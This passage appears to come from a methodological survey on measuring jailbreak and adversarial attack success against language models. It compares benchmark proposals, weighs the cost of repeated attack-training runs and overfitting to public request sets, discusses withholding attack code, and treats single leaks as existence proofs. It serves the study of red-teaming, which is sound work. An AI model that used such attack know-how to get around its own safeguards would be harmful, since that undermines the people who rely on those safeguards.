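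| Proposal | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Meaning of the rate, suitable requests, judge errors by target and attack | Number of runs, tuning, training queries |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Records needed to check or recalculate a rate, matched baselines | Choice of statistical test, number of runs |
| Maple and colleagues | Variation between an attack's configurations | Which configurations to include, extra attempts, judge errors |
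| RobustBench | Classifiers, distortion budget, standard attacks | Query costs and comparisons of black-box attacks |
| HarmBench | Requests and judge | Choice of configuration within an attack |
| JailbreakBench | Runnable attacks and test settings | Whether results hold for other requests |

None of these proposals fully covers attacks that learn a policy. McFadden and colleagues give the closest guidance, asking for repeated training runs, a random-action baseline, and a short statement of the training budget and access an attack needs.

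### The cost, and what researchers can do with less

Repeating whole training runs is expensive. The 20 final agents in the invented comparison used 40 million training queries, which would cost $40,000 at a tenth of a cent each. Maple and colleagues left commercial models out of their study because the queries needed to test many configurations would have cost too much.

Researchers who can train only one agent can limit their claim to that agent and publish its result on every input. They can't then claim that the training method is better, but others can still test the agent or add their own runs. Similarly, Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report every configuration they ran, rather than to run every possible one. Saving detailed results takes little work compared with repeating an experiment because the original records were inadequate.

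### Tuning to the benchmark

If everyone uses the same public requests, researchers will choose attack settings that suit those requests, and developers can train models to refuse them. Success rates would remain comparable but would predict success on new requests less well. Even if nobody intends to exploit the benchmark, picking the best of 36 configurations on 100 requests selects partly for luck.

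Benchmark organisers can reduce this problem by keeping some inputs secret and replacing them regularly. Secrecy conflicts with publishing the result for each input, but they can release those results when they retire the inputs. Keeping some old inputs in each new edition would show whether a change in success rates comes from the attacks or from the test.

Fang and colleagues are more concerned that benchmarks become outdated because they lack new attacks. Their software agents took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working attack, so a benchmark could include attacks soon after publication. But their standard comparison still uses the public AdvBench requests, and adding attacks doesn't stop people from tuning to those requests.

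### Releasing attack code

Publishing a working attack helps criminals as well as researchers, but withholding the code makes the results harder to reproduce. In one rebuilt jailbreak, details found only in the code accounted for about half of the attack's success. An attack on a classifier of small images is unlikely to hurt anyone, while a policy that disguises malware could be useful to a criminal immediately.

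Much of the statistical checking doesn't require the attack itself. A paired test and a two-level bootstrap need only an identifier for each input and a record of whether each run succeeded. Researchers could publish these along with query counts, training settings and reward code, and give the trained weights or successful prompts only to people who agree to conditions. Anyone could then verify the calculations, but only people with access to the weights or prompts could check that the attack produced the results. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend releasing enough for an audit while handling sensitive outputs with care.

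### When one success is enough

Some attacks don't need a success rate. If a developer says that a model will never reveal a password, one verified leak disproves the claim, however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an existence proof and exclude it from their criticism. Requiring ten training runs before anyone could report such a weakness would only delay the repair.

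A single success doesn't show which of two attacks is stronger or which of two models is safer, since both models may eventually fail. An attack that never succeeds in testing may still have a nonzero success rate. If it fails on all of n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n, so after 300 failures the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A different attack might also succeed more often.
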